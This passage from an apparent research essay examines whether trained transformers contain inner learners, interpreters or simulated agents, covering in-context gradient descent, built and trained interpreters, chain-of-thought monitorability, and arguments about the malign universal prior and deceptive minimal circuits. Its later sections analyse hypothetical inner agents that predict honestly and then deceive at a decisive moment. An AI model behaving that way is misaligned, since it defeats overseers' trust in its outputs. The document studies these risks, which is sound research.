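Since a² averages 1, the network's predictions are on average only a fifth of what they should be, however long the sequence is. Zheng and colleagues found the same in simulations. So an inner learner can match the algorithm the theory describes exactly and still fail to learn the task.

They also proved that training doesn't lead to plain gradient descent when every sequence starts with a vector of ones. They summarise this by saying that trained transformers will generally not perform it, but the proof covers only that starting vector, and they leave the general case open. In their simulations, the network seemed to learn preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix A before each step:

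w ← w − A ∇L(w)

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* for linear transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. On regression problems with bell-curve inputs, and with some restrictions on the weights, the best possible network takes several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioning matrix A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The learning rule therefore contains information about the training data. An analyst who identified it only as "gradient descent" would miss this and might wrongly expect it to work equally well on inputs with a different covariance.

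### Pretrained language models

Critics have argued that the small experiments provide little evidence about whether ordinary language models learn from examples in this way. Much of the dispute has been about a stronger claim by Dai and colleagues in 2023 that examples in a prompt have the same effect on a language model as fine-tuning its weights on them. The regression networks do much less than this, since they run gradient descent only on a tiny model inside the network.

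In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They gave it up to eight examples in a prompt, fine-tuned a copy on the same examples, and compared the ten words or word-parts that each version rated most likely to come next. These lists overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. On AGNews, a test of sorting news stories by topic, accuracy was 42% after fine-tuning on eight examples and reached 69% only with 512. The model generally did better with examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may recognise the task and apply what it learned in training.

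They also argue from the order of the examples. A standard gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA's answers changed considerably when they shuffled the examples in the prompt. The answers changed more than those from versions of gradient descent that do depend on order. This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, but it doesn't exclude every gradient-based learner. In a language model, each position can only use earlier positions, so if several layers each carried out the regression construction, the early examples would receive corrections based on less data than the late ones, and the result could depend on order.

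The smaller claim is harder to test because nobody knows which part of a language model would hold the inner model. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one set of attention weights in a single middle or late layer, and again found a clear gap. They couldn't try every possible part, and concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

Some of the evidence for the strong claim depended on how researchers measured similarity. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated Dai and colleagues' comparison and added a model with random, untrained weights. This model can't learn in context, but it scored about as well as the trained one on the similarity of attention outputs. On the similarity of attention patterns, the trained model scored clearly higher on some datasets and the same or slightly lower on others. They also showed that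 one of the original measures could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

Deutch and colleagues give a structural reason to doubt the strong claim. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals from later layers, but during a forward pass a layer has access only to earlier ones. When they changed fine-tuning so that each layer learned from its own output alone, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns, but these scores are still low. They say their criticism isn't about the regression results, where "gradient descent" means something different.

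*Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), a doctoral thesis on networks that learn how to learn, reports that transformers pass through distinct phases. They first memorise, then identify which known task they are facing, and finally learn new tasks in general. If language models do something similar, they might recognise familiar tasks and learn new ones, so recognition and learning needn't be rival explanations. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents two theoretical accounts, one in which transformers imitate gradient descent and another in which they average over the hypotheses that fit the prompt.

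*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests this indirectly by letting current models update their weights by gradient descent while reading a document. Models with softmax attention reduced their prediction error by 5–20% and predicted better than they had with the whole document in view. Models that combine standard attention with linear attention gained less than 1%. The paper attributes this to the running state that these hybrid models keep, which it says already does the adapting. That would fit the regression results, which are clearest for linear attention, but the update method might also suit some architectures better than others. If the softmax models already did the equivalent of these gradient steps in their activations, the extra steps would probably have helped them less.

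There is strong evidence that training can produce an inner learner, and that in very simple networks that learner uses gradient descent. Large language models get better at a task when given examples in the prompt, but none of this work identifies the learning rule they use.

### What the learning rule tells an analyst

Where researchers do know the rule, they can use it to predict, without running the network, how it will respond to prompts that nobody has tried. In the two-example case, the layer goes halfway to the right answer because 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. This holds for any slope, as long as the inputs are 1 and 2. With inputs of 5 and 10, the factor is 0.1 × (5² + 10²) = 12.5, so the layer's answer will be 12.5 times the right answer. Swapping the two examples will not change the layer's answer in either case.

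The sequence networks showed something resembling a harmless form of pseudo-alignment. After training, von Oswald and colleagues gave them ordinary regression problems, written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks improved with more examples but did worse than they could have, because the first layer pairs every item with the next one. It correctly pairs x₁ with y₁, but it also pairs y₁ with the unrelated x₂. A prompt with n examples produces n − 1 of these false pairs, which can make the error rise briefly before it falls, as also happens in language models. The objective "fit all neighbouring pairs" was right for every training sequence but is slightly wrong for this new kind of prompt.

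But to know what the network has learned on a given occasion, an analyst also needs the prompt. The analyst can then either derive the learned model from the rule and the prompt, or measure it. Measuring is easy in the regression case. If changing the new input from 3 to 4 changes the prediction from 3 to 4, the learned slope is 1. With ten input dimensions, it takes ten such measurements. The result holds only for that prompt up to the point of measurement, because the next example may change the slope.

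The regression case is about as easy as a second level of analysis could be, because researchers knew in advance that the learned model would be a list of slopes. When a language model learns the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase from a long prompt, nobody knows what form the result takes in its activations, and changing a few inputs won't be enough to find out. The regression learner is also much more limited than an interpreter, because its examples can only set the slopes.

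### An optimiser without plans

The word "mesa-optimiser" can make the regression networks sound more like agents than they are. Their objective, which researchers can write down exactly, is to reduce the prediction error on examples already in the prompt. They don't choose actions, represent future consequences or have any way to make the examples easier to predict. The Sokoban network does look ahead, but it has no stored score for its plans.

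It is debatable whether one gradient step counts as optimisation in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The layer never calculates the error L(w) or compares two values of w. One could equally describe its output as a weighted sum of the examples' y values, where each weight depends on how well the example's x matches the new input. Optimisation is a more natural description when there are many layers, since each layer improves on the previous layer's answer. Von Oswald and colleagues call the sequence networks a "toy model" of mesa-optimisation.

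An inner learner that learned from rewards would be closer to an agent, because it would be learning how to act. Kirsch's thesis includes networks of this kind, which adapt their behaviour to new environments. The analyst would have to recover a policy, rather than a list of slopes, from the activations, and the policy might change while the network was acting on it.

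## Whether training can produce a general-purpose computer

The argument for repeated interpretation depends on training being able to produce an interpreter, and not just an inner learner that sets slopes. People who say that a transformer "is a computer" may be claiming any of four things:

1. Some choice of weights makes a transformer a universal machine.
2. People can construct such weights by hand.
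3. Training can find such weights when researchers set out to train an interpreter.
4. The ordinary training of large language models does find them.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that gradient descent would reach them. And even if a network learns an interpreter when trained specifically to do so, a chatbot may not contain one.

### Why a single forward pass is not enough

The fixed number of layers limits how much work a single forward pass can do, and adding layers raises that limit but doesn't remove it. A universal machine can't have such a limit, because some programs run for far longer than their length suggests and some never stop. On the four-instruction machine from earlier, the program SET 0 followed by JUMP 1 runs forever.

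Writing out intermediate steps does remove this limit, because each new token gives the model another forward pass and the text serves as its memory. To run a program for the four-instruction machine, a model could write down the current line number and the contents of the register after each instruction. The next few passes would read the latest entry, look up that line in the program and write a new entry. These passes do the same small job each time, so a program that runs for a million steps needs no more layers than one that runs for ten.

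*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer of constant size can simulate any Turing machine if it can write enough steps. Later proofs cover transformers closer to real models. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues have settled the question for standard softmax attention.

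Looping is the other way to remove the limit. The output of the last layer goes back into the first, and the same layers run again for as long as the program needs. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, used this to build a machine from a fixed number of layers. Its input, which they describe as a punchcard, holds both the instructions and the memory. The machine needs only one kind of instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or less. A suitable sequence of these instructions can perform any computation.

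These results all assume unlimited memory. Real models have a maximum text length, or a table of fixed size if they loop, so, like a laptop, they are universal only within the limits of their memory.

### Interpreters that people have built into transformers

In March 2026, Percepta announced that it had put a working computer inside a transformer. The system, described in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which languages such as C can be compiled. The network has seven layers and uses only 36 numbers per token. Its weights encode how to carry out instructions, and it receives the program as input tokens.

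As the program runs, the network writes a trace. To compute 3 + 5, for example, the program has instructions to put 3 on a stack (a pile of numbers with the latest on top), put 5 on the stack, add the top two and output the result. The network writes 3 and records that the stack has grown by one. It does the same for 5, then writes 8 and records that the stack has shrunk by one. It then outputs 8 and stops. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

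The network can't erase anything it has written. To read a memory slot, it has to find the place in the trace where it stored the value, and it does this with attention. Each entry for slot j has the key (2j, −j²), and a request for slot i has the query (i, 1). The match score is then

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j = i. When the network looks up slot 3, the entries for slots 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, so it reads the right one. Because each key has only two numbers, the software can treat keys as points on a plane and find the best match without checking them all. Lookup time grows with the logarithm of the trace's length, so searching a million entries takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million. Tzamos reports that the system writes more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, and that it solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

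Percepta compiled these weights rather than training them, so its system is no evidence about what training finds. Secondary accounts disagree about this, partly because the article says at one point that "the model learns an interpreter". But the next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights", and the Percepta code page describes the software as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights. Tzamos also promises that the network will execute any correct Sudoku solver correctly, which nobody could promise of a trained network based on tests.

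Turkcan's Loom, from April 2026, is a looped transformer with eight layers, and Turkcan states that none of its weights are learned. Each forward pass carries out one instruction. The program, data and working registers all sit in a single table of numbers that the network updates on every pass. In the standard version, the table has 1,024 columns: 32 for working space, 64 for data and 928 for instructions.

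The layers work like the stages of a simple processor. The first fetches the current instruction, the second reads the numbers it refers to, and the third follows pointers to other memory locations. The fourth subtracts, the fifth writes the result to memory, and the sixth and seventh choose the next instruction. The eighth rounds off small numerical errors. Loom has 22 instructions, but it does all its arithmetic in one layer because it turns every operation into a subtraction. To add 3 to 5, it computes 5 − (−3), and to copy a number, it subtracts 0 from it.

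Turkcan wrote a separate, conventional interpreter for the same instructions, and it gave the same results as the network on every program tested. The demonstrations include Snake and a simple three-dimensional shooter, which run on the same weights. As with the four-instruction door, an analyst could know why every weight has its value without knowing which game the network is running.

Loom was built by hand, and its weights look very different from those of an ordinary network. About 99.9% of them are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values. An analyst who examined them would quickly suspect that someone had designed the network. A trained interpreter would probably lack this tidy structure, even if it followed the same rules.

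### Training a transformer to execute programs

The best evidence that training can find an interpreter comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained an ordinary transformer as one. They designed a small language called MicroPy, which has functions, conditions, recursion (functions that call themselves) and objects whose attributes a program can change. It has only seven basic operations besides calling functions and looking up variables. One picks between two expressions depending on a condition, and another tries an expression and undoes its effects if the expression fails. MicroPy has no built-in arithmetic, so a program that adds two numbers has to work through lists of bits.

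The network receives the definitions of the functions, the current state and an expression to evaluate. It then writes the next small step, which either looks something up or replaces an expression with a simpler one. Suppose that a program defines not(p) as "if p, then false, otherwise true". A simplified evaluation of not(not(true)) would go like this:

1. The outer "not" needs the value of its argument, so the network starts on not(true).
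2. It looks up the definition of "not" and records that p is true.
3. It looks up p, finds that it is true, and picks "false".
4. The inner calculation is now finished, so the surrounding software erases its working. The text that remains is not(false).
5. The network goes through the same steps again and gets "true".

Step 4 erases text using a method called PENCIL. When the text consists of earlier material α, followed by the working β and its result γ, PENCIL deletes β and leaves αγ. The network writes special markers to show where the working starts and ends. The software applies this fixed rule and does not help decide the program's next step.

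When a model writes out its reasoning in the ordinary way, the text grows in proportion to the number of steps, and models get worse at finding information as the text gets longer. With PENCIL, the length depends on how much memory the calculation needs at any one time. In the tests, multiplications took up to 7,552 steps but never needed more than 2,197 tokens of text.

The training programs were random and had no purpose. One generator sampled whole programs, ran them and turned the steps into training examples. Random programs seldom reach some situations, such as a particular nesting of unfinished operations, so a second generator started from a chosen situation, built a program that would reach it and kept only the relevant step. No training program ran for more than 128 steps. The network had 59.5 million weights in ten layers. It trained on roughly 500 billion tokens, which took about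 a week on eight graphics processors.

Xu and colleagues then tested it on programs they had written themselves:

| Task | Programs | Steps tested | Longest run | Token accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy bits | 9 | 2,250 | 422 | 100% |
| Flip bits | 9 | 3,060 | 572 | 100% |
| Add | 9 | 12,753 | 2,365 | 100% |
| Multiply | 9 | 24,379 | 7,552 | 100% |
| Check a solution to a logic puzzle | 36 | 10,015 | 628 | 100% |
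| Solve a logic puzzle | 180 | 172,251 | 5,020 | 100% |

Solving each puzzle means setting every variable in a formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The network made no errors, and its longest run was about 60 times as long as anything in training.

This is a striking result, but the 252 programs cover only six algorithms, applied to bit strings of 2 to 10 bits and to formulas with two to four variables. The 60-fold increase in length is also less demanding than it sounds, as Xu and colleagues point out, because with PENCIL the network only ever has to get the next step right from a fairly short text.

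The tests can't rule out a low error rate either. They found no errors in 224,708 steps, but if the steps are treated as independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 75,000. At that rate, a run of 7,552 steps would finish without an error about 90% of the time, while a run of a million steps almost never would. Percepta's compiled interpreter doesn't have this problem, at least if the compiler is correct. Xu and colleagues also report only one training run, so it isn't clear how reliably training gives the same result.

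### What happened when the training data had gaps

Xu and colleagues also describe two failures by networks trained on less varied data. In one, the network had to copy a list of about 52 memory changes, which was longer than any it had written in training. It got the first 107 tokens right, wrote the name of the wrong object, then copied the remaining 200 or so tokens correctly. The output was well formed and showed no sign of an error. The correct name was in the network's input but wasn't among its ten most likely choices.

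The other program that failed used a function with no arguments, though every function in the training data had at least one. The network made seven mistakes over 3,544 steps, all near calls to this function.

Adding examples of both kinds to the training data fixed both problems. The researchers had expected these two gaps because they had designed the language, but they can't be sure there are no others. Anyone who understands how to call a function with three arguments can also call one with none. The weaker network evidently hadn't learned this general rule, although it was right on more than 99.7% of the steps. An analyst who studied it on typical programs might well have concluded that it was a correct MicroPy interpreter. To predict its behaviour on the program that failed, the analyst would have needed to know both the program and where the network's rules differed from MicroPy's.

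The way Xu and colleagues trained their network also limits what their result implies about other networks. The training data gave the correct next move of a MicroPy interpreter at every step, so the network was trained directly to imitate an interpreter. The argument about inner programs is mostly about interpreters that appear because they help with some other task. Gradient descent can clearly reach an interpreter by small improvements when it has step-by-step guidance, but finding one from final answers alone may be much harder.

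An earlier experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues comes closer to the by-product case. According to Xu and colleagues, the experiment trained networks to predict the output of random programs without showing them the programs or the internal state of the machine that ran them. A network could do well either by working out which program was running and then running it, or by recognising common patterns in the output. Good predictions alone therefore don't show that the network contains an interpreter.

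### A fixed network that imitates other networks

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, use "universal" in another sense. Their network never changes, but it can reproduce the output of any transformer of a certain size if it gets the right input layer. That layer, the embedding matrix E, turns each token into a list of numbers, and here it also acts as the program. If T is the transformer to imitate and UT the fixed network, then for every input X,

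UT(XE) = T(X)

For example, suppose that T has one layer and represents each token by a single number. It multiplies that number by 3 to get the query, by 5 to get the key and by 7 to get the value. The matrix E can do all three multiplications in advance, so that a token with the number 2 becomes the list (6, 10, 14). The fixed network uses the first number as the query, the second as the key and the third as the value. Changing the 3, 5 and 7 in E lets the same fixed network imitate a different T.

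With more layers, E also has to prepare the numbers that later layers will use, for every possible route through the network's attention heads. There are H^L routes for H heads and L layers, so two heads and three layers give eight. Liu and colleagues prove that any fixed network that works by reproducing T's attention patterns needs a list of more than H^(L/2) numbers for each token. With 12 heads and 12 layers, as in GPT-2 small, that comes to about 3 million numbers per token, compared with the 768 that GPT-2 small uses.

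The construction also depends on leaving out the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. Apart from attention, the remaining steps are all multiplications by fixed weights, so E can do them in advance. The construction is therefore far from a practical machine for running GPT-2. It isn't universal in Turing's sense either, because it can only do what a transformer with the same number of layers can do in one pass.

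Liu and colleagues also prove that the fixed network doesn't have to be designed. If its weights are drawn at random from a bell curve and the lists are long enough, it is universal in this sense with probability 1. In experiments, gradient descent found embeddings that made such networks balance parentheses and follow chains of references with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

This is a reason not to read much into the word "universal". A network full of random numbers can be universal in this sense, so proving that a trained network is universal would show nothing about what training did to it. Nearly everything specific to the task is in E, and even the experiments train only the program, not the fixed part.

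### Whether ordinary language models are interpreters

A language model that follows a procedure in its prompt may be interpreting it or only recalling what similar procedures usually produce. One could try to tell which it is doing by changing what the instructions mean. For example, a prompt could define ADD as "replace the number in the register" and SET as "add to the number in the register", and then ask the model to run a program. A model that interprets the definitions would do as well as before, while one that relies on the usual meanings would do worse. Success would be fairly good evidence that the model can interpret short programs when it writes out its steps, but it wouldn't show which part of the network does the interpreting, or whether the model could run a long program without making mistakes.

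Evidence about how reliably language models compute is mixed. Tzamos wrote in March 2026 that leading models still made mistakes in basic addition and failed on simple Sudokus without outside tools. Xu and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models did badly on longer sums and harder logic puzzles than those they had trained on. Newer models may do better than the ones tested. Failures like these don't show that a model has no interpreter inside it, since a person who knows long multiplication also makes mistakes over hundreds of digits.

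Xu and colleagues tested one recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, on MicroPy itself. They gave it the language's source code and asked it to predict 996 steps from their test programs. It could use tools, so it wrote its own version of the MicroPy rules in Python and ran that. It got 72.6% of the steps exactly right. The errors came from differences between its version and the real rules, especially in how they track changes to memory. The test therefore measures how well the model can rewrite an interpreter, and gives little evidence about whether the model itself contains one.

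A model that can run Python has much less need to execute long programs in its own activations. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building search into a system might reduce the pressure to learn it, and the same could be true of code interpreters. If so, wider use of tools would move much of the inner program into ordinary code, which is easier to read.

Attention-based designs can provably solve any problem a standard computer can, given enough time and memory. This theorem is about what some weights could do, and doesn't show that the weights of any particular language model hold a general-purpose computer rather than a great many specialised circuits. Some writers still go straight from such proofs to a claim about ordinary training. A blog post by the Poggio Lab at MIT, for example, uses the theorem to support its claim that when people train a language model on a large dataset,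 "Gradient Descent is the programmer" and the result is an algorithm compiled into the network.

Better evidence would have to come from inside a model. Researchers could, for example, look for activations that represent the current line of a program, overwrite them, and see if the model continues from a different line. If this worked with the same activations in many unrelated programs, it would be reasonable to say the model had something like Loom's instruction pointer. Neither Tzamos nor Xu and colleagues tried this on an ordinary language model. The claim that ordinary training produces a general-purpose interpreter is plausible for short programs whose steps the model writes out, but close to untested for programs run entirely in the activations.

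### Where an analyst could read the inner program

The hardest case in the argument for repeated interpretation was a network that assembles its own instructions in its activations. None of these systems does that. Each keeps its program in a known place:

| System | How the weights came about | Where the program is | Where the working memory is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percepta's interpreter (Tzamos) | Compiled | Input tokens | A written trace that keeps growing |
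| Loom (Turkcan) | Worked out by hand | Columns of a fixed table | Other columns of the same table |
| MicroPy network (Xu and colleagues) | Trained on an interpreter's steps | Input text | Text that PENCIL shortens as it goes |
| Fixed universal transformer (Liu and colleagues) | By design or at random | The embedding matrix | Activations |

An analyst hardly needs to look inside the network to follow a program running on the interpreters of Tzamos, Turkcan, and Xu and colleagues. Each forward pass does at most one small step, and the result goes into a record in a known format. Anyone can check that record by running the same program on a conventional interpreter, as Turkcan did. The analyst still has to read the program, and a trace of a million steps is not easy to read, but programmers have had tools for this kind of work for decades.

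PENCIL erases its working as soon as the result is available, so someone who looks at the text halfway through a run sees only what the network still needs. To keep a full record, the surrounding software would have to save each step before erasing it, which is easy but has to be set up deliberately.

Current language models also write out much of their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought looks like the trace of an inner program, but there are several reasons to trust it less than Percepta's trace. If it were as dependable, researchers could do the second analysis by reading it, which would remove most of the worry about inner programs in these models.

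Xu and colleagues' training data specified the correct content of every step. Training a language model to reach good final answers doesn't constrain the intermediate text in this way. That text also has no exact rules that a conventional program could use to check whether each sentence follows from the last. A forward pass through a large language model can also do far more than one small step, so the model can do a lot of computation between two written words. As a modest example, Gemma-3-27B prepares a rhyme several words ahead, so its activations contain information about the rhyme before anything in the text reveals it.

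Researchers can test how much a written step matters by changing it. In Percepta's system, if someone replaced the 8 in the trace of 3 + 5 with a 9 before the output instruction, the network would output 9, because it has no other record of the sum. If a language model gave the same answer after someone changed a crucial number in its reasoning, the answer can't have depended on that number alone. The model might have corrected the error or computed the answer separately.

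The answer may also differ from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, the extent to which someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing, was declining in GPT-6 Astra. An analyst therefore can't assume that the chain of thought will be as good a guide to a new model as it was to its predecessor.

Tzamos suggests compiling programs directly into a network's weights, so that they never appear as tokens. This would matter little to an analyst who had the source code, but one who had only the weights would first have to discover that they contained a program.

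*A Programming Paradigm for Fuzzy Functions* describes a trained version of the idea for tasks that are hard to state as exact rules, such as sorting messages or repairing badly formatted text. A small language model, which the paper calls an interpreter, stays fixed. Each program is an adapter, a separate 23-megabyte (approximately) set of weights that changes how the model behaves. With these adapters, a model with 0.6 billion weights got 73.78% of answers exactly right, compared with 68.70% for a 32-billion-weight model prompted with instructions.

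The term "interpreter" applies only loosely here, since the model doesn't carry out a list of instructions one by one. But the arrangement does separate a general machine from the program it runs, and nobody can read the program, which in this case is the adapter. When a prompt tells a model to sort urgent messages from routine ones, a reader can at least see what the author wanted. To find out what an adapter will do with an unusual message, an analyst would have to run the model on that message or begin a new mechanistic analysis of several megabytes of numbers.

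## Whether pressure for short or fast solutions removes inner computers and simulated agents

People either built the interpreters described so far or trained a network to imitate one. For an interpreter to appear as a by-product of some other task, training has to favour it over other solutions to that task. Hubinger and colleagues expected a preference for short descriptions to encourage inner search and a penalty on computing time to discourage it. Theorists have studied extreme forms of both pressures, which no real network matches, because they are easier to reason about.

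### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes the preference for shortness to its limit by making predictions with the Solomonoff prior. If |p| is the length of program p in bits, the prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print x

To predict the symbol after 0101, we compare M(01010) with M(01011). Suppose only two programs mattered, a 10-bit one that prints 01010 and a 13-bit one that prints 01011. The first has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. No computer can calculate the prior, also called the universal prior, exactly. Running time doesn't affect the weights, so a program that needs a trillion years counts as much as one of the same length that finishes at once.

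Mark Xu uses an invented language in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* to explain why short programs often contain interpreters. The language is Python, except that programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. A program with 1,000 letters would take 10,000 if written directly, but about 1,040 if the programmer types "exec" the long way and puts the rest in quotation marks. For nearly every task, the shortest program is therefore an interpreter with an ordinary Python program as its data. Such a program would lose any safety feature that the new language had and Python lacked.

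The argument about simulated agents has the same structure. Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, and another simulates the whole universe from its beginning. The second might be shorter, because the universe may have started in a simpler state than the room is in now, although the program also has to specify where to find the typing. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe has simpler laws, this could be the shortest program, and its inhabitants would then control part of the prediction. They could predict accurately for a long time and then give a false answer when an important decision depended on it.

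Mark Xu estimates how short a program that simulates a universe of reasoners could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He allows about 6 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for which cell to read and when. The total is 16 bytes, and he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000. He thinks the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so any program that still fitted them would be about that long, and including a universe of reasoners would add very little to its length.

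These numbers are guesses, and the estimate for the starting pattern is the most doubtful. Its 8 bytes describe a square of 64 cells. The evidence that such a small square could be enough is that patterns of 10 or 12 cells can grow for ever or copy themselves, but those abilities are far short of intelligence.

### Objections and replies

A program that predicts honestly and then turns harmful does not need extra code for the switch. The program only specifies the laws of a universe, and the switch follows from the inhabitants' reasoning about their situation. This answers the natural objection that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts honestly, because it has to include the switch.

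The inhabitants might also be unable to control the output. The simplest instruction for reading a Game of Life universe is to read one cell starting at the first moment, long before anyone exists to change it. Christiano answers that harmless programs have a similar problem, since a program that predicts someone's typing also has to specify where and when to start reading. The harmful program only has to be simple compared with others that predict equally well.

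The effects of different universes on the prediction might cancel out, but one universe could dominate because weight halves with each extra bit of description. A universe that takes 20 fewer bits to describe has about a million times the weight.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* makes the more basic objection that the inhabitants can't simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, because nobody can compute it. At best they can simulate someone who uses a practical approximation. Such an approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly, so it would give very little weight to a program that simulates a whole universe, including galaxies irrelevant to the question. The inhabitants could therefore influence the exact prior but couldn't work out how they wanted to influence it, and they would have little influence on the approximations they could simulate.

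A commenter replied that people often influence processes they couldn't carry out themselves. An expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess how the government decides whom to trust, without building a copy of the government. The essay's response was that approximating a system that contains itself is unusually delicate, because small errors at one level can change what happens at every other. I think

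 the expert's case shows that such influence is possible, but guessing whom a government trusts is much easier than choosing the exact symbols that would sway a decision in another universe.

A review published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that any sufficiently capable system is at risk, whether or not it uses Solomonoff induction, if it prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations. Such a system might conclude that it is inside a simulation and start serving the supposed simulators. The reviewer thinks this could happen to neural networks too, but Mark Xu says the argument might not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. A forward pass can't simulate a universe, so the argument could apply to a network only if the network reasoned in some cruder way about who might be simulating it. None of the experiments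 described earlier found anything like this.

### Whether the smallest circuit is free of simulated agents

Christiano blames the problem in Solomonoff induction on "too much compute". A small Boolean circuit can't do much computation, because it has few logic gates and each gate operates only once. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether even the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a simulated agent (he calls it a "daemon") that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals.

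He suspected not. A circuit of 1,000 gates might use 940 to work out a forecast and 60 to decide whether to report it honestly. If it decides to be honest on every input that counts, a designer could remove the 60 gates and make the circuit always report its forecast honestly. The result would be a smaller circuit that could never decide to deceive anyone, so the original wasn't the smallest.

This is hard to turn into a proof, partly because nobody has a precise definition of such an agent. The forecast and the decision might also be tangled together, or even scrambled as thoroughly as an encrypted message. A smaller circuit might then exist even though no efficient procedure could derive it from the larger one, which rules out the most obvious kind of proof. Christiano didn't think the question had much practical importance in itself, since nearly all real training methods strongly favour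 simplicity, but he hoped answering it would produce useful concepts.

*Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* uses a toy model to examine why a system would consult a simulated agent. Agent A wants a rocket design and can ask a simulated agent, B, for one. A design works if a scrambling function turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros. Finding a working design by trial and error takes about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) attempts, but checking one takes a single evaluation of the function. B already knows a working design that secretly serves B's goals. A can confirm that the design works, and prefers a treacherous rocket to none. If A had all of B's information, A could ignore B's message and choose a design directly. The danger therefore comes from the difference in their knowledge, which Christiano's definition of a well-informed overseer is meant to remove.

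Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed a counterexample to Christiano's conjecture. Developers train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that later games will be different, so during training it imitates another agent, chosen so that the best reply to that agent's strategy has a serious weakness. The smallest circuit that predicts these moves has to reproduce the imitated agent. The developers win the training games with the best reply, and the opponent exploits that reply's weakness in the later games. The agent comes from the data, so one could say that the preference for small circuits isn't the cause.

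*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) gives a counterexample that doesn't need an opponent. If a circuit has to solve enough different tasks of the form "classify this image, given these training examples", the smallest one may train a model on the examples and then run it. The circuit is under pressure to find a model with little computation, but the model it finds needn't be the smallest or fastest one. Christiano's reasoning applies only to the outer circuit.

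The formal part of the argument combines many tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the smallest one that does well enough on the whole set. If that circuit produces a deceptive model on any of the tasks, it also does so within the combined task. As a commenter pointed out, the proof uses no property of deception or of search. It only shows that a problem with a set of tasks implies a problem with a single task, so the conclusion depends on assuming that the smallest circuit would learn and that what it learned would sometimes be deceptive.

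Another commenter doubted that assumption, because a circuit could store good solutions directly instead of learning them. Hubinger answered that storage grows with every task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For example, a general method for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve is far more compact than a list of answers. The commenter accepted that a full list would be too large but still expected good heuristics to beat learning. Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his own question. He still saw some hope in penalising computation, if developers could get the inner search to take the same precautions as the outer one.

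### A penalty for running time

A circuit can't repeat a step without using more gates, whereas an ordinary program can. The speed prior keeps Solomonoff's preference for short programs and adds a penalty for time. A program of length |p| that runs for t steps has a weight proportional to

2^(−|p| − log₂ t) = 2^(−|p|) / t

Doubling the running time therefore adds the same penalty as making the program one bit longer. *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) uses this to argue that an agent that searches for a solution has no advantage over a program that already contains it. Suppose the solution is one of 2^100 possibilities. Writing it into the program takes 100 bits, and trying every possibility takes 2^100 steps, which adds the same penalty as 100 bits. The essay assumes that a cleverer search needs built-in knowledge, and that the penalty for those extra bits cancels out the gain from fewer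 steps. It calls the argument "very fake" and offers it as inspiration for a real one.

A commenter gave a counterexample to the assumption, a system of 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns that are each 0 or 1. If there is one solution, storing it takes up to 1,000 bits. Trying every combination takes up to 2^1,000 steps, which also counts as 1,000 bits. Eliminating one unknown at a time, the standard method, takes roughly 1,000³, or a billion, steps, which counts as only about 30 bits. The method also has a short description that doesn't grow with the problem, so a program that computes the answer can have far more weight than one that stores it. Solving equations doesn't require an agent, but the example removes the general reason for thinking that a computed answer can never have more weight than a stored one.

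The penalty is also mild. Even 10^120 steps add only about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, compared with the million bytes in Mark Xu's estimate. A real network's fixed number of layers limits a forward pass much more severely than this penalty does. Within that limit, though, ordinary training doesn't reward speed. A standard transformer takes the same time to process a given input whatever its weights are, so a solution that needs half the layers isn't any faster.

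### What each level of interpretation costs

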